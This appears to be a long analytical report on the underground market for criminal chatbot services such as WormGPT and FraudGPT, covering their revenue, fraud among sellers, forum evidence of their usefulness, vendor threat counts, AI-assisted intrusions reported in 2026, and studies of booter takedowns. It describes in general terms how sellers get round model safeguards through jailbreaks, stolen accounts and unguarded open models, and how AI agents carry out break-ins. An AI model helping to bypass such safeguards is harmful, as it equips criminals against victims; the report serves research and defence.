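The amounts in coins suggest another explanation. The study reports totals of 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. Its value of $26,783 for the bitcoin implies a price of about $111,000 a coin, but the price that summer was between roughly $26,000 and $30,000. Its value for the ether implies about $640 a coin, when the price was between roughly $1,600 and $1,900. At the prices of the time, the bitcoin was worth roughly $6,300 to $7,200 and the ether roughly $3,900 to $4,600.

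| Address | Payments | Published total | Published average | Total from coin amounts | Average from coin amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | $26,783 | $992 | $6,300 to $7,200 | $230 to $270 |
| Ether | 57 | $1,542 | $27 | $3,900 to $4,600 | $68 to $80 |
| Both | 84 | $28,325 | $337 | $10,100 to $11,800 | $120 to $140 |

The converted figures fit the price list much better. SOCRadar puts the original monthly fee at around €60 to €100, and the average Ether payment of $68 to $80 is at the lower end of that range. About eight yearly licences and 19 monthly ones, with no private installation, would produce the Bitcoin average. Lin and colleagues also report checking that the payments matched the selling prices, which is hard to reconcile with payments averaging $27. The study does not resolve the mismatch, and the error could be in the coin amounts. But the widely repeated figure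 of $28,325 may be more than twice what the addresses received.

Both totals leave out some of the income. Cybersixgill's *New WormGPT crimeware generates malicious code and phishing lures* reproduces an advert offering payment in five cryptocurrencies, but the addresses cover only two. The first traced payment came on 20 July, more than three weeks after the product went on sale on 28 June. A rival seller with his own Telegram channel may have used other addresses. BTCPay Server, the payment software behind one of WormGPT's shops, normally creates a new address for every order, so payments there could also have gone to other addresses.

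The developer claimed 200 paying customers, who would have brought in at least $22,000 at €100 each. The 84 traced payments, some of which may be renewals, account for fewer than half of those customers. Either he exaggerated or most of the money went somewhere that was not traced.

The traced sum also includes payments for which buyers may have received nothing. Payments continued until 12 September, about a month after the project closed, and the researchers' own order was among those that never produced a login. The sum is revenue before expenses. The developer told Krebs that he had done only 30 to 35 per cent of the work, with other coders contributing, and there were servers to pay for.

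Lin and colleagues cite a report that Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service, had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If only a tenth of them paid, the service would take in about $28,000 a month, as much as the higher estimate of WormGPT's revenue over its whole recorded life. Demand for uncensored chatbots extends well beyond crime, which may be one of the smaller sources of that demand.

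### How sellers find customers

A typical advert is a forum post of a few hundred words that gives the product's name, price and capabilities, with a contact or a shop link. The most persuasive part is usually the screenshots of the chatbot answering criminal requests. Lin and colleagues collected 45 requests from such screenshots, and 35 of them were for malicious code. Six of the 14 services promised to do anything, but their screenshots showed little beyond malware and phishing.

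Some sellers give a forum member free access, called a "vouch copy", in return for a public endorsement. Three of the 14 services in *Malla* offered one. XXXGPT's seller put his demonstration on Poe, Quora's chatbot site, where it stayed up from July 2023 until at least March 2024 although it broke Poe's rules. This gave him free hosting from a respectable company and let buyers try the product without giving him anything.

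Buyers' comments were informative but easy to miss. Only ten of the 25 adverts had any feedback. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT repeatedly got good reviews, and all four were among the nine services the researchers managed to obtain. Forum members accused the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD of fraud, and the researchers obtained none of those. The accusations were in other discussions, so a buyer who read only the adverts would not have seen them.

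WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 looked, with a pinned notice about server maintenance. At an unrelated Russian service whose leaked code researchers studied, about 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid. If the same share of WormGPT 4's subscribers paid, it would have about 29 customers and bring in about $1,400 a month. That is a guess based on one other service, but it shows how small the business behind such a channel could be.

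#### Press coverage

Journalists and security companies give the services free publicity. The number of adverts recorded in *Malla* rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023, when WormGPT was in the news. Press attention may have attracted imitators, but those were also the first months in which sellers could see someone else apparently making money.

News coverage can exaggerate a product as well as publicise it. The maker of KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper with a Telegram channel of 180 members, reported more than 500 registered users, and Unit 42 attributed that count to him. CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* instead described a dedicated community of about 500 developers who update and adjust the tool.

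Publicity was dangerous for WormGPT's developer. By August 2023 he was telling Krebs on Security that he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. He had deleted the original HackForums advert and replaced it with one that stressed privacy. Yet in late July he had assured a forum member that malware written with WormGPT would almost certainly escape most antivirus programs. Krebs published his name on 8 August, and the project closed within about a day.

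#### Borrowed names

On 9 August somebody offered Evil-GPT on BreachForums for $10 as an alternative to WormGPT. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, WormGPT's sales had stopped the day before, but Outpost24 dates the closing announcement to 9 August. A forum member who said he had tested Evil-GPT reported that it needed an OpenAI account key, so buyers were paying for a short program that connected them to a model they had to pay for separately.

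Anyone can reuse the name of a closed service, since no seller can sue over it. Forum users were asking to buy the WormGPT project on the day it closed. In 2024, Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found DarkBERT and WormGPT back on sale, with WormGPT offered in "original", "advanced" and "ultimate" versions. *Malla* also lists a BreachForums product advertised as an upgraded FraudGPT, though there is no good evidence that FraudGPT itself ever worked.

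A famous name attracts attention, but buyers can learn nothing about the product from it. This suits sellers who want quick sales. A competent seller has little reason to build a reputation, because others will use his name as soon as it becomes valuable.

### Sellers who deliver nothing

Three services, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, took the researchers' money and sent no login, although their websites promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared. Other buyers on the forums described the same experience with WormGPT. In Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, several victims confirmed that FraudGPT's seller had cheated them too. All five services that Lin and colleagues failed to obtain cost $80 a month or more, while most of the cheaper ones were real.

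FraudGPT's seller shows how a reputation from one trade can sell products in another. Outpost24 traced him back to at least 2019 as a vendor on dark-web markets, where he claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales. His first adverts for AI services, in July 2023, claimed more than 3,000 successful users. The product was only a few days old, so he seems to have carried the figure over from his old business. Within a week he was offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT, and soon DarkGPT, while insisting that he was only a middleman.

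Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model. WormGPT's team had needed months to prepare one, while this seller had supposedly launched four at once, and the researchers found only promotional videos. They guessed that the services, if they worked at all, passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

Impostors cheated buyers who had picked a real product. WormGPT's HackForums seller warned that he had only two official threads and that everyone else was a reseller or a scammer. His supposed developer was then running a separate Telegram channel that also carried warnings about scammers, so a newcomer could not tell which warning to believe.

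Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports a good deal of scepticism about criminal language-model services on four crime forums. SOCRadar describes a July 2023 thread in which a would-be buyer questioned WormGPT's developer about the underlying model.

#### How distrust limits a market

In 2010 the Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio published *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a paper about the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers. Other researchers had added up the goods on offer and concluded that the trade was enormous. Herley and Florêncio argued that the channels were full of "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing, and who in effect taxed every honest deal. They drew on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average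 price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls.

Suppose a month of a working service is worth $v$ to a buyer and a share $r$ of sellers are cheats whom he cannot identify. He will pay at most $(1-r)v$. An honest seller whose costs are $c$ per customer can stay in business only if

$$c \le (1-r)v$$

If a working service is worth $100 and half the sellers cheat, buyers will pay no more than $50. An honest seller with costs of $60 then leaves the market, while cheats, who have no costs, can sell at any price. The share of cheats rises, the price buyers will accept falls again, and the honest seller with the next highest costs leaves.

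Criminal model services do not collapse like this, because an honest wrapper costs so little to run. At $4 a customer and the same $100 valuation, an honest seller could survive until 96 per cent of his rivals were cheats. Distrust therefore keeps prices low without emptying the market. It does more to deter sellers from spending months training a model, because they would have to recover the expense from buyers who cannot check whether they did the work. That would help explain why researchers seldom find a custom-trained model even though sellers often claim to have one.

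Herley and Florêncio also thought that criminals with trusted partners would avoid open channels and do their profitable business elsewhere, leaving newcomers and rippers to trade with each other. If the same is true here, the adverts that researchers count come from the least productive part of the trade. Counting them would overstate how much these services earn and miss whatever skilled groups use in private. There is little direct evidence about the private trade.

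The argument has limits, because a buyer can test a chatbot in a five-minute free trial, whereas card numbers in a chat channel could not be tested without being used up. Forums have also since developed ways to manage distrust, such as reviews and guarantors, trusted members who hold the payment until the goods arrive. The trader buying Claude cookies on Exploit invites suppliers to use a guarantor. This works well for a single delivery of cookies but does little for a subscriber, who needs the service to still be working in the third week.

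A seller may also misrepresent what he delivers, for example by selling a wrapper as a custom model. The wrapper passes the free trial, satisfies the guarantor and may earn good reviews. The customer overpays but gets a working tool. This is worse for the public than a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing, because the customer can use the tool to commit crimes.

### Booters as a business

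Researchers know much more about the finances of booters, which have sold cheap monthly plans for more than a decade. Alice Hutchings and Richard Clayton questioned booter operators for a 2016 study. They were mostly young men who found the work easy money, advertised on the forums where they had learned the trade, and claimed to offer legitimate network testing while admitting that customers attacked other people. WormGPT's launch advert carried a similar disclaimer, denying responsibility for any harm buyers caused with it.

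A few booters took most of the money. In 2016 the journalist Brian Krebs obtained the database of vDOS, then one of the largest booters, and reported that it had taken in more than $600,000 in two years. Several other booters relied on vDOS for their attacks, and Vu and colleagues later recorded the same kind of wholesale supply among newer booters.

Sellers of AI services can supply one another wholesale too. Kriminal's operators offer an API that other people's programs can use, and the discount reseller that Trellix found sells only API access. But the capacity behind a small booter usually belongs to another criminal who wants the business, while most wrappers rely on a legitimate AI company that doesn't. It is unknown whether income is as concentrated among AI sellers, because only WormGPT's has been traced. WormGPT took in $28,325 in less than two months, and if the lower total is right,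 it was earning about a quarter of what vDOS did.

Making money from a criminal service tends to get harder over time. In a 2021 article, *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier and several co-authors used interviews and forum posts to describe the daily work of running criminal infrastructure. Booter operators have to keep finding machines that can amplify their attacks, replace the ones that stop working, deal with blocked payment accounts and answer customer complaints. The researchers compared this to an ordinary systems administrator's job, but with less security and no prospects, and found that boredom and burnout drove some operators to quit.

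Sellers of AI services have similar upkeep to do. Sancho and Ciancaglini observe that OpenAI disables jailbreaks as it finds them and criminals then have to find new ones, so a wrapper needs constant repair. Sellers also have to replace stolen accounts. Luciferus's seller avoids some of this work. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Markovic reports Sophos's view that a model without safeguards stays usable longer than a jailbreak that a company can patch.

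WormGPT's team secured the service poorly. Outpost24 reports that in July 2023 a customer posted the address of the program behind the chatbot. The program required no password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. The seller also shared screenshots that only partly hid the address of his login page, and Outpost24's analysts worked out the rest and found the server. The server was still running some days after he announced that the project was over.

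## Is the market growing, and do its products help criminals?

In 2023 Lin and colleagues found only 11 vendors selling language model services to criminals. Security companies now report a much larger trade and say criminals use AI tools across their routine work. Academics who study crime forums find that many users are curious about the services but hardly any have benefited from them. If the academics are right, closing the services would spare few victims, even if it removed many adverts.

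### The case for growth

Halcyon, which sells anti-ransomware software to companies, has reported the steepest rise. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, covers a June talk by Cynthia Kaiser, a Halcyon executive and former deputy cyber director at the FBI. Her team looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five specialised markets. Posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026.

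Kaiser also described better packaging. Telegram bots run shops without staff, taking and tracking orders and dealing with customers. One product is a call-centre system, trained on more than 150,000 calls, that works in 25 languages and plays background office noise to reassure victims. But most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen access to ordinary AI services, which was also the cheapest option, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account.

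Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminal groups, found mentions of criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Group-IB, which sells threat intelligence and fraud protection, found that mentions of AI on dark-web forums had risen 371 per cent since 2019, according to Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*. Group-IB also found several vendors renting out self-hosted criminal models from $30 a month, with more than 1,000 users between them.

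Rapid7, Sophos and Trellix all sell software and services for detecting attacks, and their 2026 reports mainly describe what criminals offer and how they use it. Rapid7 argues that AI now helps criminals with routine work such as drafting phishing emails, researching targets, forging documents, translating messages to victims and sorting stolen files. Even a mediocre model would help a gang that has to answer hundreds of victims in languages it can't write, or an extortionist with a million stolen documents and no time to read them.

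Criminals also appear willing to pay for AI skills. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or partner with people who can use AI. Some advertisers already known for recruiting coders and fraudsters now wanted prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for models. A job advert is better evidence of demand than a sales advert, because the person posting it expects to spend money. But Sophos gives examples and no totals, so the size of the increase is unknown.

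### What the companies counted

| Company | What it sells | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | Protection against ransomware | Posts mentioning AI crime tools | 38 in December 2025, 1,486 in February 2026 |
| Flashpoint | Threat intelligence | Posts mentioning criminal AI toolkits, January to June 2026 | More than 22 million |
| Group-IB | Threat intelligence and fraud protection | Mentions of AI on dark-web forums; users of self-hosted criminal models | Mentions up 371 per cent since 2019; more than 1,000 users |
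| Rapid7 | Security software and monitoring | Types of criminal AI tool | A description, with no count of listings |
| Sophos | Security software and monitoring | Selected forum and Telegram posts | More recruitment of AI specialists since January 2026, with no total |

None of these companies counted sellers over time. Halcyon counted posts, and one seller can post many times, as the busiest vendor in Lin and colleagues' 2023 data did. Halcyon's categories also include deepfakes and stolen accounts, so its count could have risen without any new criminal chatbots. The count also started very low, at 38 posts across 102 channels, forums and markets, so a few active advertisers could multiply it in two months.

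Flashpoint's total comes to about 3.7 million posts a month, some 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February, so the two companies cannot have been counting the same thing. Flashpoint says that sellers of criminal AI operate mostly on messaging platforms such as Telegram, where they spam their adverts, and a count of posts would include every repeat.

Group-IB measures its 371 per cent increase from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when fraudsters had little reason to discuss AI. Its user figure is more informative and suggests a small business. A thousand subscribers paying the minimum of $30 would bring in $30,000 a month, shared among several vendors. More expensive subscriptions would increase that, but not enough to make this a large criminal industry.

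Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* cites a higher estimate of users from the South Korean security team ASEC, based on a leaked WormGPT database with records of 19,000 subscribers. It is unclear how many of them paid. About 5 per cent of registered users had paid at the Russian service whose source code leaked, and the same share of 19,000 would be 950 people. That would be growth, since it is nearly five times the 200 customers that WormGPT's original developer claimed, but it assumes that WormGPT's users paid at the same rate as the Russian service's.

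Thrive's article also gives Halcyon's figures, 38 posts in December and nearly 1,500 in February, but presents them as its author's own count. The article should not count as a second measurement that confirms Halcyon's.

An expert quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* suggests a better measure, the share of all criminal products and services that sellers advertise as AI-powered. This share would not rise just because forums became busier or researchers watched more channels. Sellers have good reason to mention AI, so the measure would miss few products that use it, but it would include many that had merely been given the label. Sophos found one seller promoting an updated copy of Cobalt Strike, a long-established hacking tool, by advertising a connection to Claude. The same expert cautions that advertising these products does not mean criminals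 have adopted them.

These companies can benefit from alarming their customers, but some of what they say works against that interest. Rapid7 describes the market as volatile and exposed to hype, and notes that many services are short-lived or deceptive. Sophos did not test the sellers' claims and says only a limited number of criminals have generative AI in their toolkits. These admissions make the modest claim that AI saves criminals time more believable than the large percentages.

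### Quality tests from 2023

Lin and colleagues tested what the products could do. In the tests of malicious code, the cheap Evil-GPT beat the much more expensive XXXGPT. The researchers also tested phishing emails and websites on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

The results showed that some of the services could produce basic criminal material, but they are out of date because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, models, tools and guardrails have changed considerably since. In addition, the testers were researchers who knew what to ask for and could judge the answer. A buyer who can't read code may get the same output and be unable to use it.

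### What forum members say about the tools

The main evidence against the services comes from their intended users. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. They used 13 search terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "AI", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with a matching post. This gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then kept only the 97,895 started in or after November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

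This number is a poor measure of how much criminals discuss AI, because "model" can refer to a phone and one passing mention was enough to include a thread. The researchers therefore used software to sort the threads into 122 topics. The 11 topics about AI never contained more than 100 threads a month, and fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any time. The true numbers are probably higher, because when the researchers checked the sorting against six boards devoted to AI, the software had failed to assign 43.7 per cent of the threads to any topic.

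Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads, which they chose in three ways:

- 300 at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 spread across the topics
- 2,603 that a language model running on their own computers had picked out as being about "vibe coding" or "vibe hacking", which means describing a program or an attack in plain words and letting an AI write it

The threads picked by the model make up 81 per cent of the reading. They were longer and more relevant than the others, though about a fifth of the picked threads had nothing to do with AI. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would have been wholly misleading, because most forum members were using AI for other things. But the bias helps in judging whether AI was useful to criminals. The researchers had told the model to look for people who said that AI had helped them overcome an obstacle or changed how they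 worked, so success stories were more likely to be picked than in a random sample.

Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that anyone had used criminal model services, which they call "Dark AI", to learn to hack or to build something that worked. Forum members were interested in the services and often asked for free access. They speculated about the future of hacking and posted excited screenshots of a chatbot discussing illegal subjects, usually in general terms. Those who tried to get working code out of the services complained that the output needed a lot of expert correction. Hughes and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of 160 forum threads, collected by a security company, which found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI.

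Sellers kept advertising new services on most major forums until late 2024, but discussion of these services had been falling since early that year. Forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, and later complained that jailbreaks stopped working within days or weeks. The researchers count this as a success for guardrails.

Skilled members did find ordinary chatbots useful for fixing errors and writing routine code, as programmers elsewhere do. Such requests seldom need a jailbreak. Beginners benefited less. One member posted a method for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to get malware past Windows' built-in antivirus. Another replied that he would be celebrating if he were a threat analyst and this was the competition.

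#### Why the services might not help

Hughes and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that writing code was never the main obstacle. Beginners can already get scripts, templates and ready-made malware from the forums, free or for a small fee. Other people have usually tried these, so beginners don't need a chatbot to write new, untested versions. They struggle more with running the business, which means avoiding bans, finding victims and turning the proceeds into spendable money.

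The second explanation is that newcomers join forums for company and status as well as for knowledge, and a chatbot can't give them a reputation among other hackers. The researchers compare playing with a criminal chatbot to installing Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing that beginners like to install because it makes them feel like hackers. Someone who buys a subscription for that reason may add to the market's sales without ever attacking anyone.

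#### Silence as evidence

The study depends on people writing about what works for them, and criminals have reasons not to. Suppose $U$ people use a service, a share $s$ of them find it really helpful, a share $w$ of those write about it, and a share $c$ of what they write is somewhere the researchers can see. The number of visible success stories is then

$$R = U \times s \times w \times c$$

If one user in five benefited, one in 20 of those wrote about it, and half of the posts were on forums in the archive, there would be one visible story for every 200 users. These shares are invented, but with them a market of 100,000 users would leave 500 stories, which two careful readers could hardly miss. A market of 1,000, about the number Group-IB reported, would leave five, and the readers could miss them all. The forum study is therefore good evidence that the services have not helped large numbers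 of criminals, but it can't rule out that they have helped a few hundred.

Hughes and colleagues give good reason to doubt that successful users simply keep quiet. Members of the same forums wrote at length about other ways they made money with AI. They mass-produced blog posts for advertising revenue, sold e-books written by ChatGPT and used cloned voices in romance scams. They shared their methods even though they often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. If criminal chatbots had worked as well, similar guides should have appeared, along with a secondary trade in add-ons and lessons.

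Falling discussion of criminal chatbots is harder to interpret. Discussion of automating articles with AI also peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that the methods had matured and members no longer needed to discuss them. The same could be true of criminal chatbots, but unlike the article writers, chatbot users had not been reporting successes before the decline.

The forums are also losing members, and their users complain about it. This may explain some of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because discussion of Claude and of AI coding assistants grew over the same period. Movement to other platforms is a more serious problem. The researchers studied forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations, and that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. Flashpoint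 names Telegram as one of the main places where people sell criminal AI, so a study of forums could show a decline while sales continued elsewhere.

### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. The 77,395 added threads cover seven months and average about 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600 a month before. Some of these may be older threads that the first collection missed, but an increase this large suggests that discussion of AI rose sharply at the start of 2026, which matches the timing of Halcyon's surge.

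The researchers read 575 threads from the new sample, again mostly ones picked by a language model. In January, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, just as legitimate programmers did. They used it mainly to write the ordinary software that any online business needs, legal or not. Members began requesting and advertising AI "skills", which are ready-made instructions that teach a model a task. They also talked more about phone farms, racks of real handsets that make automated accounts look like separate people, and noticed more sellers offering fake access to Claude.

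Success stories remained rare. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and experienced members complained about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. People often announced a finished program and then reported that they couldn't make money from it. Some fraudsters were taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income.

Forum members' use of mainstream AI was patchy up to the end of 2025 but normal by mid-2026, so the new sample changes half of the original finding. The other half stands, because the researchers report no revival of criminal model services in 2026 and still see no major disruption of hacking. But they read far fewer threads than before, and their sample ended two months before Britain's cyber-security agency began to see a change in actual attacks.

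### More attacks, few criminal chatbots

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber attacks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out a break-in itself, trying one weakness after another. Their makers designed them for red teams, the specialists whom companies pay to attack their systems as a test. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

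A framework needs a model to run it, and the NCSC identified "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as the sources. It did not mention WormGPT or any similar chatbot, and it saw no new kinds of attack. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity.

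*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar account from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of them use older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness. Attackers who can do this don't need a $50 subscription to a chatbot that writes code for them to paste.

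AI-assisted crime can therefore grow while the specialised services stay marginal, and its growth may be taking customers away from them. Flashpoint reports that more criminals are running automated tools on their own machines, which reduces their need to buy specialised AI services. This would also explain why the two kinds of evidence disagree. Someone who runs a free model at home doesn't advertise, subscribe to anything or ask for help on a forum, so neither the vendors' counts nor the academics' reading would include him.

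Resold access is different, because it is part of the criminal market and the NCSC linked it directly to attacks. It also made up a large part of what Kaiser found on sale, and Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in mainstream accounts on the forums. ReliaQuest describes an emerging business that sells subscriptions to criminal chatbots alongside discounted accounts, jailbreaks and custom tools built by specialists. By this account, the market may be growing and helping criminals mainly by reselling ordinary AI companies' products.

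The NCSC's statement included no figures, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials were describing a surge in newly found software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true, since reports of incidents take time to accumulate, but together they suggest that the evidence of a rise was still recent.

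The agency is also more likely to notice some uses of AI than others. The frameworks send a burst of attempted attacks on everything a target has online, which defenders can detect, whereas a phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other email. The rise the NCSC saw is in the kind of attack for which criminals least need a chatbot, and its figures would not show whether fraudsters were getting better results from the services sold to them.

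*Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds little evidence that AI has changed how ransomware extortionists operate. AI makes some steps of an attack more productive but leaves the business model unchanged. This agrees with Rapid7's description of a productivity aid and with what skilled forum members told one another. Rapid7 also says that criminals don't need a purpose-built criminal model to sort through stolen data if they have access to a capable one.

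The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers. The split matters because AI companies can cut off only the second group.

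## The case for seizing sites and arresting operators

AI companies can cut off a seller who depends on their models, but they have no hold over one who runs an open-weight model on a rented server. Police and courts can act against both, because each needs a website or channel to take orders and a person to run it. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. A few sellers serve most of the buyers, so a small number of seizures can disrupt most of the trade.
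2. Rebuilding is costly, because a seller who loses his site also loses customers.
3. Some operators quit once the police have reached them.

The argument also depends on buyers not moving straight to another seller. The booter trade offers a test of this, because police seized booter sites in 2018, 2022 and 2023 while decoy machines logged the attacks.

### How the model measures a fall

Collier and colleagues modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, because daily counts varied too much. Their model accounts for the trend and the month. It also has a separate term for Easter, because attacks rise in the school holidays and the date of Easter changes each year. Each intervention has its own coefficient, which measures the gap between actual and expected attacks.

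The seizures of December 2018 show how to read such a coefficient. On 19 December the FBI announced that it had arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domains, which took seven booters offline at once. The model starts from a constant of 10.289 and adds 0.010 for every week that passes. The seizures came about 133 weeks in, so without them, and leaving aside a small adjustment for the month, the model predicts

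$$\log \mu = 10.289 + 0.010 \times 133 \approx 11.62, \qquad \mu \approx 111{,}000$$

attacks a week. The published coefficient for the operation is −0.393. Adding it brings the logarithm down to about 11.23, which is roughly 75,000 attacks. The starting level makes no difference to the percentage, which depends only on the coefficient:

$$e^{-0.393} - 1 \approx -0.325$$

Attacks were about a third lower than the model predicted, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 37 per cent (coefficient −0.469 to −0.316).

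The width of that interval depends on how much random variation the model allows. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that the variance equals the mean. At 111,000 attacks a week, the typical random swing would then be about 330 attacks, or 0.3 per cent, and almost any ordinary wobble would look like the work of the police. Collier and colleagues used a negative binomial model instead, which lets the variance grow much faster than the mean:

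$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t) = \mu_t + \kappa \mu_t^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of attacks in week $t$, and $\kappa$ is estimated from the data. When the market is noisier, $\kappa$ is larger and a fall in attacks must be bigger to count as significant.

### Five falls between 2016 and 2018

Attacks were significantly below the model's predictions in five periods, each of which coincided with an event that people in the booter trade would have heard about. The percentages below were converted from the published coefficients in the same way.

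| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | 95% interval | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section and bans adverts | October 2016 | 30% | 25–35% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case | December 2017 | 24% | 15–32% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | 21% | 12–30% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, with other police action | October 2018 | 40% | 34–46% | 8 weeks |
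| FBI seizes 15 domains | December 2018 | 32% | 27–37% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall, which lasted 13 weeks, came after HackForums banned booter services, without any seizures. The forum acted after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Buyers lost the place where they found and compared booters, and Collier and colleagues regard the ban as a kind of takedown because it closed many shopfronts at once. The ban may not explain the whole fall, because in early December 2016, during those 13 weeks, police in 13 countries acted together against booter customers and arrested 34 people.

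Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after a British teenager received a suspended sentence for offences relating to vDOS. They also fell after a court sentenced one of Mirai's creators to home confinement. Mirai was software that hijacked large numbers of devices and used them to flood targets. But attacks did not fall significantly after April 2017, when a British court imposed the harshest of the three sentences, two years in custody, on the young operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser. The falls also varied widely between countries. After the Mirai sentence, attacks on Poland fell by 47 per cent for two weeks, while attacks on Russia did not change significantly.

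Even seizing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, disrupted the trade only briefly. Attacks did not fall until about a fortnight after the takedown, and they recovered within a few weeks. Several smaller booters also disappeared, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's capacity, but they had carried out few attacks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

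The December 2018 operation hit several large booters at once and affected the market for longer. Before it, the market consisted of three big booters and many small ones. The FBI closed two of the three, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Some new booters opened straight afterwards but closed within weeks. According to the booters' own counters, growth resumed only in March 2019, when one of the seized booters came back under a similar name.

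The size of this effect is less certain than the interval suggests, because every Christmas in the data falls within an intervention period. The 13 weeks after the HackForums ban cover Christmas 2016, the three weeks after the vDOS sentence cover Christmas 2017, and the FBI's operation covers Christmas 2018. The model can still estimate a seasonal pattern, but only by assuming that each intervention had the same effect in every week of its period. If attacks usually dip at the end of December, some of the drop attributed to the police may be seasonal.

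### Why another study found no relief for victims

In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues found no significant fall in the attacks that reached victims after the same seizures. They used traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other.

To learn what a booter attack looks like, the researchers first paid four booters to attack a network they had set up. An ordinary package produced about 1.4 gigabits a second on average, enough to knock out a home connection or a small website. A premium package costing $178.84 peaked at about 20 gigabits a second, roughly a quarter of what the seller had promised.

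These attacks use reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers, known as reflectors, and forges the victim's address as the sender. The reflectors send much larger replies to the victim. An attack therefore produces two streams of traffic, one from the booter to the reflectors and one from the reflectors to the victim.

Kopp and colleagues compared the requests sent to reflectors and the replies from them in the 30 and 40 days before and after 19 December 2018. At one provider, requests to time servers (NTP), a common type of reflector, fell to between 27 and 40 per cent of their earlier level. At the exchange, requests to Memcached reflectors fell to between 23 and 28 per cent. But neither the replies nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. The researchers concluded that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the reflectors stayed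 online and other attackers could use them.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Collier and colleagues used data from decoy reflectors, which record requests, and both studies found that requests fell. The studies disagree about victims, and much of that disagreement comes from which victims Kopp and colleagues could count.

Their count of systems under attack covered only attacks through time servers, because those had been the most reliable in the attacks they bought. According to Collier and colleagues, the fall that December was mostly in attacks through LDAP servers, which companies use for staff directories. A count limited to time servers would miss most of it.

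The count also left out small attacks. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues included a target only if it received more than one gigabit a second from more than ten reflectors, which removed 78 per cent of the possible targets. At the exchange, the count may have missed larger attacks too. When the researchers had a booter attack their own network through time servers, only about 19 per cent of the traffic arrived by the exchange's shared links, and the rest came through a paid connection that the exchange's records leave out. If other victims had similar connections, an ordinary attack of 1.4 gigabits a second would have appeared in those records as less than 0.3 and would not have been counted.

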